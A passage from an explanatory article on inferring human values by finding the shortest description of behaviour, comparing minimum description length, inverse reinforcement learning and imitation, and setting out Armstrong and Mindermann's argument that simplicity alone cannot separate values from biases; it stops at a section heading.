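# Inferring human values by compression: description length as a guide to what a person cares about

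## What does it mean to infer values by compression?

Inferring values by compression means finding the shortest description that reproduces a record of what a person does, then using that description to identify what the person cares about. The idea draws on statistics, computer science and the philosophy of mind. Much of the current interest comes from AI safety researchers, who want machines to act on human values that nobody has managed to write down in full.

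Suppose Joan buys lunch at the same canteen every working day. The canteen offers two dishes a day at different prices, and the till records which one she takes. If she mostly takes the cheaper dish over a hundred lunches, she presumably values money. But on some days she takes the more expensive one, and compression is one proposed way to decide whether those days point to a second thing she cares about, a lapse, or nothing at all.

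### Policies, rewards and planners

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. A *policy* specifies what a person does in every situation, and the till records a sample of Joan's. A *reward function* scores actions or states by how much the person values them. A function that scores whole outcomes, such as a year's savings or a friendship kept, is usually called a *utility function*. A *planner* maps reward functions to policies and represents the person's rationality, biases and limits. If Joan wants to save money but misreads the price board when she is tired, the wish to save is part of her reward function and the misreading comes from her planner.

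Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the formal version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every pair of state and action, a policy π assigns an action to every state, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a *decomposition* of the policy. An observer never sees p or R directly, and even with unlimited time can learn only π, because once every action is predictable, further watching adds no information.

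Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a planner and solves for the reward. The compression approach is an attempt to infer both the planner and the reward from the same record of behaviour.

### Description length and the two-part code

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a given language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and that imbalance alone makes it possible to shorten the string to roughly 7,200 bits. Any regularity in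 data allows a shorter description, so we can measure how much we have learned about the data by how far we can shorten it.

If the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest description of x is called the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) defines this quantity, K(x), as the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts.

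Human behaviour is never as clean as 0001 repeated, so a description needs some way of coping with exceptions. A *two-part code* first states a model and then states the data with the model's help. Its length is

L(model) + L(data given model).

The second part lists only the model's errors, so it is short when the model fits well. Grünwald illustrates the tradeoff by fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but it has many coefficients to write down. A straight line takes little space to write down but leaves large errors to list. The total length is smallest for a curve in between, which is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

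The *minimum description length principle* is to choose the model that minimises this sum. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) traces the principle to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction, which inspired Jorma Rissanen to formulate it. Chris Wallace and his co-workers developed a closely related principle without knowing of Solomonoff's work.

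Statisticians have since found shorter codes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the two-part code "generally suboptimal" and goes on to a code that never states the model's parameters explicitly. Someone looking for values would be worse off with that code, because it has no separate model part, which is where the values are supposed to be.

### Why short should mean probable

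Minimising the two-part sum is the same calculation as looking for the most probable hypothesis under a particular prior. Vitányi and Li start from Bayes's rule for a hypothesis H and data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D).

Taking the negative logarithm (base 2) of both sides gives

−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises −log P(D | H) − log P(H). An efficient code uses −log P(D | H) bits for data to which the hypothesis gives probability P(D | H), so the first term is L(data given model). If the prior is P(H) = 2^(−L(H)), the second term is L(model), and the total is again the two-part sum. This is called a *simplicity prior*, and each additional bit needed to state a model halves the model's prior probability.

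Vitányi and Li prove the equivalence for the ideal case, in which Kolmogorov complexity measures length. The proof requires, among other things, that the data look random relative to each hypothesis under consideration, with no pattern left over. They also warn that the best single hypothesis need not give the best prediction. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence gives the first possibility a probability of 2/3. The best hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average of the two, 4/9. Similarly, a machine that acts only on the shortest account of a person's values ignores the other accounts, even when they are nearly as short.

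### A hundred lunches in bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit Joan's hundred choices to a receiver who already has the menus, the prices and a record of who sat at her table. (The numbers are invented.) She chose the cheaper dish on 80 days and the more expensive one on 20. A friend was with her on 20 days, and she chose the more expensive dish on 18 of them. On the 80 days without a friend, she chose it twice.

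The sender writes rules in a vocabulary of 32 words, at 5 bits a word, and ends each rule with the word "stop". With two dishes on offer, a raw list takes one bit per lunch. A sender who uses a rule has to list the exceptions, with 7 bits for how many there are and then a number that identifies the days. There are about 5.4 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 days out of 100, so identifying 20 exceptions takes 69 bits. Identifying 4 takes 22 bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* also measures the data part by the logarithm of the number of possible selections.

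| Code | Rule | Choices or exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 5 bits | 100 bits | 105 bits |
| "Always the cheapest" | 10 bits | 7 + 69 bits (20 exceptions) | 86 bits |
| "The cheapest, unless a friend is present" | 20 bits | 7 + 22 bits (4 exceptions) | 49 bits |

The rule that mentions the friend gives the shortest total description by a wide margin. In Bayesian terms, its ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable than "always the cheapest" before the record is considered. But the record is 2^47 times more probable under the rule with the friend, so that rule ends up 2^37 times more probable, or about 137 billion to one.

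The same arithmetic limits how long the rule gets. Another "unless" clause would add at least two words, or 10 bits. Accounting for one of the four remaining exceptions saves 4 bits and accounting for two saves 9, so a new clause shortens the total description only if it accounts for at least three. A clause about one odd Tuesday in March would make the description longer, so it is left out and that Tuesday is treated as noise.

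The 49 bits describe Joan's policy. They suggest that she is thrifty and that company affects what she orders, but they don't show why it does. She may enjoy a good meal more when she shares it, in which case the friend belongs in her reward function. Or she may be afraid of looking mean and order against her own wishes, in which case the friend belongs in her planner. She would order the same lunches either way, so the 49 bits can't settle which explanation is right.

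### The basic proposal

What compressing behaviour produces depends on the format of the model part, so it does not produce values on its own. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to recorded behaviour in simulated tasks, with a model made of *skills*, which are reusable stretches of action such as going to a particular room. The skills could not be chosen by fit alone, because one skill per complete recording and skills a single step long both reproduced the data perfectly, though neither helps much with a new task. Adding a penalty on the bits needed to name the sequence of skills favoured stretches that recur, and a program using these skills learned new tasks from fewer attempts. The method did not produce a reward function, because the model's format did not include one.

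To get values, then, one has to build the slot in. The basic proposal is to require that the model consist of a planner and a reward function, and to choose the pair that minimises

L(p) + L(R) + L(data given p(R)).

The R in the chosen pair is then the proposed account of the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume for simplicity that the whole policy π is known. In that case there are no exceptions to encode, and the proposal is to choose the shortest pair for which p(R) = π.

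One might expect that dividing a person into stable aims and stable quirks saves bits, and that the division that saves the most is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task far more succinctly than the policy that carries it out. In chess, for example, "win the game" is far shorter than a table of the best move in every position. A planner can also be reused across situations. If Joan misreads price boards when she is tired, stating that once covers the canteen, the supermarket and the railway station.

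In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls first thinking that algorithmic complexity might help in this way. He came to think that it does not, and his paper with Mindermann argues that simplicity alone cannot separate values from biases.

Joan's case suggests how close in length candidate pairs can be. One pair has a reward function with two items, money saved and good food in company, and a planner that picks the option with the highest score. Another has a reward function with only money saved and a planner that gives in when a friend is watching. In the 32-word vocabulary, the two might differ by about a word, and which is shorter could depend on which words the vocabulary happens to contain.

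### How much the language matters

There is a theorem about this dependence on vocabulary. By the *invariance theorem*, for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because any program written in A will also run in B if one puts an interpreter for A in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of LISP and Python, where one constant bounds the difference in description length for every string.

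*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as supposing that, between reasonable languages, the constant would be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is small relative to the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but too large to be useful for the record of a hundred lunches, which takes only 105 bits. The theorem sets no upper limit on the constant. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could rig a language so that a favoured planner and reward function together are named "0" while every rival takes pages to describe. They call the question of what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem.

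The lunch example shows the effect at a small scale. If the sender's vocabulary has no word for "friend", the rule needs 45 bits to define the concept instead of 5 bits for the word. The total for "the cheapest, unless a friend is present" rises from 49 to 89 bits, so "always the cheapest" is now shorter, at 86. The shortest description no longer includes Joan's concern for company, even though nothing about Joan has changed.

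More data would fix this. At the same rates, the better rule saves about half a bit per lunch, while the definition of "friend" has to be encoded only once. After about seven more lunches, the savings would make up the 3 bits, and the shortest description would include the friend again. This is why the choice of language stops mattering for long records, though Grünwald adds that the theorem is of little help with small samples. But more data helps only when the rules predict different lunches. Two decompositions of the same policy predict the same lunches however many are recorded, so the data term is always the same for both, and any advantage the language gives one of them is permanent. This seems to me the more serious limit on using the invariance theorem to infer values.

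A second drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every input. Finding the shortest program that outputs x would require running all the shorter candidates, but some of them never halt, and there is no general method for telling which. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* explains that one can still approach K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that output x. However, there is no general way to certify that no shorter program exists. When inferring values, the "shortest" planner and reward function are therefore only the shortest pair found so far, and a shorter pair found later could have a different reward function.

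Grünwald describes the usual solution, which is to use a description method weak enough that the shortest description can be computed, and to accept that it will miss some regularities. The 32-word vocabulary is one such method. It cannot express a preference for dishes without coriander, so if Joan has that preference, the preference will show up as exceptions.

### Beliefs and desires as patterns

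The idea that we attribute beliefs and desires to people because doing so compresses their behavior is older than its use in AI safety. Its best-known statement is in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett considers a picture of 900 black and white dots that shows five black bars with some specks of noise. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few specks. Joan's lunch rules have the same form. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

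Dennett then applies this to people. Anyone who supposes that a man sees a brick coming and does not want to be hit can predict that he will duck. Making the same prediction by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from nerve to nerve is hopeless. Predictions based on beliefs and desires are sometimes wrong, but they save an enormous amount of calculation, and Dennett thinks that is enough to make beliefs and desires real.

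Dennett's test is weaker than the basic proposal. To count as a real pattern, a description has to be shorter than the dot-by-dot list, but it doesn't have to be the shortest possible. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Both have compact accounts of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well over the long run, yet they disagree about crucial cases and about which of her actions are noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right, in which case the choice between them is practical. Under the basic proposal, we would choose the account that takes fewer bits, but Dennett's argument gives no reason to think that the observer with the shorter account has found out what Ella really wants.

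### A different claim with a similar name

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), connects utility with compression in a different way that is easy to confuse with this one. He starts with an agent's known utility function u and builds a probability model M of the world in which each state X has a probability proportional to e^(αu(X)), for some positive α. States the agent likes are then more probable under M, so a code fitted to M gives them shorter descriptions. The number of bits needed for X is a constant minus a positive multiple of u(X), so raising expected utility is equivalent to lowering the expected description length of the world. (If the possible utilities are unbounded, the probabilities may not sum to one, and the equivalence needs more care.) Here the agent compresses the state of the world by acting on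 it. One commenter, localdeity, objected that the compression can be trivial: if an agent dislikes a random quarter of all the states that 100 bits can describe, avoiding them all would reduce the description length only to 99.58 bits. Wentworth's equivalence may be useful for thinking about what agents are, but it takes the utility function as its input, so it gives no method for finding out Joan's.

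## How does it differ from inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than the compression proposal and much more widely used. The main difference is that IRL takes the planner as given, while the compression proposal has to find it. Several versions of IRL also favor short answers, and the Bayesian version can be written as a search for the shortest two-part description.

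### From behaviour to reward

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of someone who makes one choice after another. It has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions, given the rest of the process. Whether a reward function explains the demonstrations depends on the planner, which is how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The classical assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. In Joan's case the states are the menus, prices and companions, the actions are the two dishes, and the learner looks for rewards that would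 make her orders good ones.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They showed that a known policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)^(−1) R is the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the policy. So the inequality means that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states.

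Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to their work, explains. The reward function should make the observed action better than the next best one by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small. The quantity to maximise is

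Σ_s [Q(s, π(s)) − max_{a ≠ π(s)} Q(s, a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The penalty pushes most rewards to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer states with any reward at all. This is already a preference for short descriptions, because a reward function that mentions two states takes less space to write down than one that mentions two hundred.

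The assumption that people always choose optimally fits them poorly. Joan ate alone on 80 days and took the more expensive dish on two of them. If nothing else set those two days apart and she never errs, she must be indifferent between the dishes. That is implausible, because she took the cheaper one 78 times.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a planner that makes better paths more probable without making them certain. They describe a path ζ by its *feature counts* f_ζ, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and give each feature a weight in the vector θ. In a world without chance events, the probability of a path is

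P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no preference that the counts do not require. The team fitted the weights to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance the driver actually covered, against 72% for a model in which drivers simply take the fastest route.

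Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior probability P(R) over reward functions and treat every observed action as evidence. Their planner chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R)),

where Q* is the value of taking a and acting optimally ever after, and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Someone who chooses like this is *Boltzmann-rational*: errors are random, and costly errors are rare. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which can keep several explanations alive at once.

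The two noisy planners are similar, but they can imply different rewards for the same driver. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. Their planner chooses among whole paths and gives each route a probability of one third. A planner that chooses turn by turn gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others. If a driver takes that first route on half of all trips, the turn-by-turn planner implies that she is indifferent among the three, while the whole-path planner implies that she prefers the one she takes most.

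### Bayesian IRL as a two-part code

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the single most probable reward function given the behaviour X (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori"):

R_MAP = argmax [log P(X | R) + log P(R)].

This is the Bayesian calculation from the previous section, with R as the hypothesis and X as the data. Reversing the signs and taking logarithms to base 2 turns it into a two-part length to minimise:

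−log₂ P(R) − log₂ P(X | R) = L(R) + L(X given R).

The prior supplies the code for rewards, and the planner's predictions supply the code for behaviour.

There is one gap to fill. Rewards are real numbers, and stating a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits, so the code has to round each reward to a multiple of some small step δ. Suppose each of the n rewards has a Laplacian prior, with density exp(−|r|/σ) / 2σ, which peaks sharply at zero. Then

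L(R) ≈ n log₂(2σ/δ) + Σ_s |R(s)| / (σ ln 2).

The first part is the same for every reward function with n entries, so only the sum of |R(s)| over all states affects the choice. That sum is also the penalty in Ng and Russell's objective. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior.

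We can apply the same calculation to Joan's hundred lunches, with α set to 1 and each lunch treated as a separate choice. If the only weight is for saving money, the best fit predicts the cheaper dish with probability 0.8 every day, and encoding her choices takes 72 bits. If we add a weight for good food in company, the best fit has a weight of 3.7 for saving and 5.9 for good food in company. It predicts the cheaper dish with probability 0.975 when she is alone and 0.1 when a friend is there, and encoding her choices takes 23 bits. The new weight shortens the encoding by 49 bits, so it is worth including even if it takes ten bits to state.

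The equivalence holds only for the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average over all reward functions, weighted by probability, because the distribution typically has several peaks. That average need not be the shortest description of anything, and it can be a poor guide to action. Choi and Kim built a chain of five states in which maximising the average reward function led to the wrong action in one state, even though they had centred the prior on the true rewards. Maximising the most probable reward function led to the right action in all five.

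Not every form of IRL penalises complexity. Choi and Kim show that maximum-entropy IRL amounts to using a uniform prior, so every permitted reward function takes the same number of bits to describe and only its fit to the observed behaviour matters. However, Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature averages adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

### Three choices that separate the methods

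Fixing the planner in advance strongly affects what ends up in the reward function. A Boltzmann-rational planner deviates from perfect rationality only through random noise, so every systematic pattern in Joan's orders must go into her reward function. The calculation above gave her a taste for good food in company. If she in fact orders the expensive dish because she is afraid of looking stingy, IRL would return the same two weights and record the fear as a taste. Joint compression at least allows the fear to be placed in the planner, because it counts the description length of both planner and reward, and the friend's influence can be encoded in either. However, it has to choose from a much larger set of candidates.

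The methods also differ in how they represent rewards. In most IRL, a person chooses the features beforehand and the algorithm finds their weights, although Arora and Doshi also mention neural networks. The taxi model's features covered road type, speed, lanes and turns. They couldn't represent a driver's wish to avoid the street where his former wife lives, so his route would have looked slightly erratic. The compression proposal, in its general form, lets the reward function be any program, so it could in principle include that aversion if doing so saved enough bits.

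However, a richer language does not by itself turn IRL into joint compression. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robotic system that infers a demonstrator's intent as an open-ended Python program, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and continuous constraints. The system still scores each program by assuming that the demonstrator is a boundedly rational planner.

Finally, simplicity does a different amount of work. In IRL the assumed planner and the data rule out most reward functions, and a simplicity term chooses among the survivors. Choi and Kim's experiments give a sense of scale. They drew the true rewards for a simulated grid from a Gaussian distribution and then inferred them twice, once with that distribution as the prior and once with a uniform prior. In their smallest test, with 36 regions, the uniform prior raised the error in the inferred weights from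 0.83 to 4.45. Yet the value lost by acting on those weights was about the same, 0.13 against 0.16. Most of what the prior contributed was detail on which good behaviour in that grid did not depend. (With 576 regions the prior mattered more, and the uniform version lost 1.06 against 0.40.)

Under joint compression, the fearful Joan and the sociable Joan fit the behavior equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on L(p) + L(R). A badly chosen simplicity measure can therefore lead us to infer values very different from Joan's, whereas in IRL it usually produces a clumsy version of roughly the right reward, provided the planner is right.

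### What behaviour leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward function. They call one *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. Expressing rewards in cents instead of euros, for example, changes only the notation. This ambiguity is removed by convention, by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The constant reward function is another case of representational unidentifiability. No experiment can rule it out, because it makes all behaviour optimal, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to succeed whenever the true reward is not constant.

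*Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when two reward functions differ but the person never faces a choice that would reveal the difference. If the vegetarian dish at the canteen is always the cheaper one, thrift and vegetarianism predict the same orders. The person's order on a single day when the vegetarian dish costs more could distinguish the two.

The general remedy is to observe the agent in more environments. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the transitions between d states at will can recover every reward to within ε, after rescaling, in a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). Their algorithm first finds the best state by offering choices between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best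 and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With a thousand states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 experiments would be enough. Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a person's life to this extent, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. There, using Ng and Russell's penalty to favor sparse rewards did not make up for watching the agent in only one maze. Across many random mazes and ten settings of the penalty, the single-maze method's best result still misjudged some state's reward by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

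Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the remaining ambiguity precise for noisy planners of the maximum-entropy kind. Noise is helpful here, because the frequency of each choice reveals how much better one option is than another, where an optimal agent reveals only which is best. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the reward functions that fit a policy π in one formula:

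r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)],

where t is the time step, s′ is the next state, and ν can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. Each choice of ν gives exactly one reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result: behaviour fixes the reward function only up to such a state-dependent term, called a *potential*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for situations the person never enters are free as well.

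The potential can hide something Joan cares about. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state. We can learn from Joan's orders how much more she wants the expensive dish when a friend is there. But if her choice of dish has no effect on whether the friend comes back, we can't learn from her orders whether she likes having the friend there at all. Researchers usually get a unique answer by using a *normalisation*, a rule that picks one of the reward functions that fit her choices, but this adds no evidence about Joan.

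This ambiguity is experimental by Amin and Singh's definitions, because the competing reward functions agree only while the transition probabilities stay fixed. If Joan can choose which canteen to visit, and her friend is in one of them, her choices begin to show that she likes company. Fully identifying the reward function may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the inferred reward function carries over to new environments without it if the observed environments differ enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent). Lack of variety is also a problem with several agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of policies can provide too little information to recover the exact reward function, or even one that preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

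All these remedies assume that the observer knows how the person plans. If the observer doesn't, there is a third ambiguity, because many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists this ambiguity alongside Amin and Singh's two categories. Observing the person in new environments does not remove it, since a different planner can account for whatever the person does there. In a related result about beliefs, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, which limits how well an observer can predict the agent's actions after the world changes.

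### Why not just imitate?

The 49-bit rule from the previous section predicts Joan's orders at the same canteen without using her reward function. Compressing a person's behaviour with a model that has no separate term for values produces a predictor of that person, and a machine that acts on its predictions imitates them.

The usual argument for inferring a reward function, rather than stopping at a policy, is that the reward function still applies after changes that make the policy fail. A copied list of turns is useless once a bridge on the route closes, but the driver's weights on motorway miles and left turns can still be used to choose a new route. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about length was also made at the start of the field. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function a "much more parsimonious description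 of behavior".

In practice the boundary between the two methods is blurred. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature averages does equally well, whatever the true weights are. That guarantee is useful for a navigation system, but it also means that the 79% match on taxi routes is good evidence that the model predicts drivers and much weaker evidence that its weights reflect what the drivers care about.

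In a forum discussion of value learning, participants considered the limiting case of imitation, a version of AIXI that learns by imitating humans. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Given enough human behaviour, the imitating version should find a policy whose program is no longer than the human's. It may recover the human's decision process and so act only as well as the human. It may instead find a shorter policy that differs from the human's, but one participant asked why that policy should be better by human values.

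I see no reason why it should. The 49-bit rule is simpler than Joan, but it is in no way an improvement on her. If one of her four unexplained lunches was a birthday treat, the rule would have her eat the cheap dish on her birthday.

The same discussion used Go to show what value learning could add to imitation. A perfect imitator trained on the games of Lee Sedol, a former champion, would play like him and lose to AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. If the learner could instead extract the reward "1 for a win, 0 for a loss" from those games, a strong optimiser could use it to play better than he ever did. But an imitator that makes errors still ends up somewhere near human performance, while a strong optimiser with the wrong reward may do far worse than the person it learned from.

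| | Imitation | IRL with a fixed planner | Joint compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is assumed** | New situations resemble the recorded ones | How the person plans, and usually a list of features | A language for planners and rewards, and that the shortest pair is the true one |
| **What is penalised** | Wrong predictions, and sometimes a long policy | Poor fit, and often large or numerous rewards | Length of planner, length of reward, and exceptions |
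| **What comes out** | A predictor of the person | A reward function, or a distribution over them | A planner and a reward function |
| **How it fails** | It copies mistakes and breaks when the situation changes | It records biases as values when the planner is wrong | It can return a short pair that fits perfectly and names the wrong values |

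## Why does simplicity alone fail to separate values from biases?

Some very short descriptions of a person's behaviour assign that person absurd values, and reversing the values in a sensible description hardly changes its length. Armstrong and Mindermann made both points in a 2018 NeurIPS paper. They proved that, in any reasonable language, certain absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible. They also argued that the sensible descriptions are longer, but left this as a conjecture.

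Martin, a hypothetical man, goes for a run on evenings when his phone reminds him to and stays in on the others. His friends would probably guess that he wants to be fit but keeps forgetting to run. A friend who believed that would set more reminders. But Martin might hate running and be unable to ignore an instruction from his phone, in which case a good friend would delete the reminders.

In the paper's setup, the observer knows how the environment works and the whole policy π, so there is no noise and no shortage of data. Since a state can include everything that has happened so far, the results also cover people whose behaviour depends on their past. Martin has two states (reminder or no reminder) and two actions (run or stay in), and we know what he does in both. The remaining task is to decompose that policy into a planner p and a reward function R.

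### Any reward function fits any policy

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

The theorem also has a converse, which is true by definition. If a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Observing behaviour therefore does not restrict R at all and restricts p very little. Martin's evenings are compatible with his loving running, hating it, or having a passion for stamps that doesn't affect what he does.

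Nobody would accept the constant planner as an account of Martin. But his behaviour can't rule it out, so the grounds for rejecting it have to come from somewhere else. In terms of probability, the likelihood of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, without some further assumption.

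Armstrong gives a smaller example in which we know even the agent's full program. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips it back. The agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch is a form of coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. The program is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which interpretation is right. Martin's phone raises the same question.

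Economists had found a related ambiguity earlier. In their models, a person has a discount factor, rewards, and beliefs about where each action leads. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites papers from 1993 onwards for the result that choices alone do not determine all three. Assuming one of them can help identify another. For example, if we assume that a serving player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the player's choices reveal something about the player's beliefs, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

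The problem also arises with the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of picking answer i over answer j as

ℓ = η + β(v_i − v_j).

Here v is the value of each answer on careful reflection, β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is a default, such as a liking for confident prose. For any proposed values, setting η = ℓ − β(v_i − v_j) reproduces the data exactly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives log odds of ℓ = 0.85. This fits if A is better by one unit, with β = 0.85 and no default. It fits equally well if B is better by one unit, with the same β and a default of 1.7 in favour of A. More labels would give a more precise estimate of ℓ, but they would not favour either explanation.

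Xing shows that if we rule out defaults, the majority's choice reveals which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much. But ruling out defaults is an assumption about the rater's planner. We also can't safely assume that attention is constant. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that sensitivity to the real difference varied by a factor of six between people.

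### What a wrong guess can cost

If behaviour fits every reward function, a system that acts on one of them may do badly by the person's true one. The usual measure is regret. Write V^π_R for the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*_R for the most that any policy can expect. Then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that every policy π satisfies

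max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

No policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst regret possible. This bound concerns agents that see a distorted version of their true reward, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. If every kind of distortion is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people by treating behaviour as a distorted signal of what a person wants.

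The proof in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an early version of the paper, pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R, so its regrets under the two add up to V*_R + V*_(−R), the gap between the best and the worst that any policy can do under R. One of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

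Suppose an app decides on which of the next 100 evenings to remind Martin to run, and each run is worth either +1 or −1 to him. Reminding him every evening has a regret of 0 if runs are worth +1 and 100 if they are worth −1. Never reminding him has a regret of 100 if runs are worth +1 and 0 if they are worth −1. Reminding him on 50 evenings has a regret of 50 in either case, which is half of the worst possible regret and the lowest that any schedule can guarantee.

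One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission objected that this theorem already belonged to Everitt and colleagues, and recommended giving more weight to the argument about simplicity. The published version credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound. Another reviewer pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning with a regularisation term still performs well enough despite the ambiguity, and complained that the paper contained no human performing a task. The bound concerns only the worst case, so it is consistent with good performance in practice. Simplicity might provide good grounds for thinking it improbable that runs are worth −1 to Martin. If it did, the app could remind him every evening with a good expected result.

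### Three degenerate decompositions

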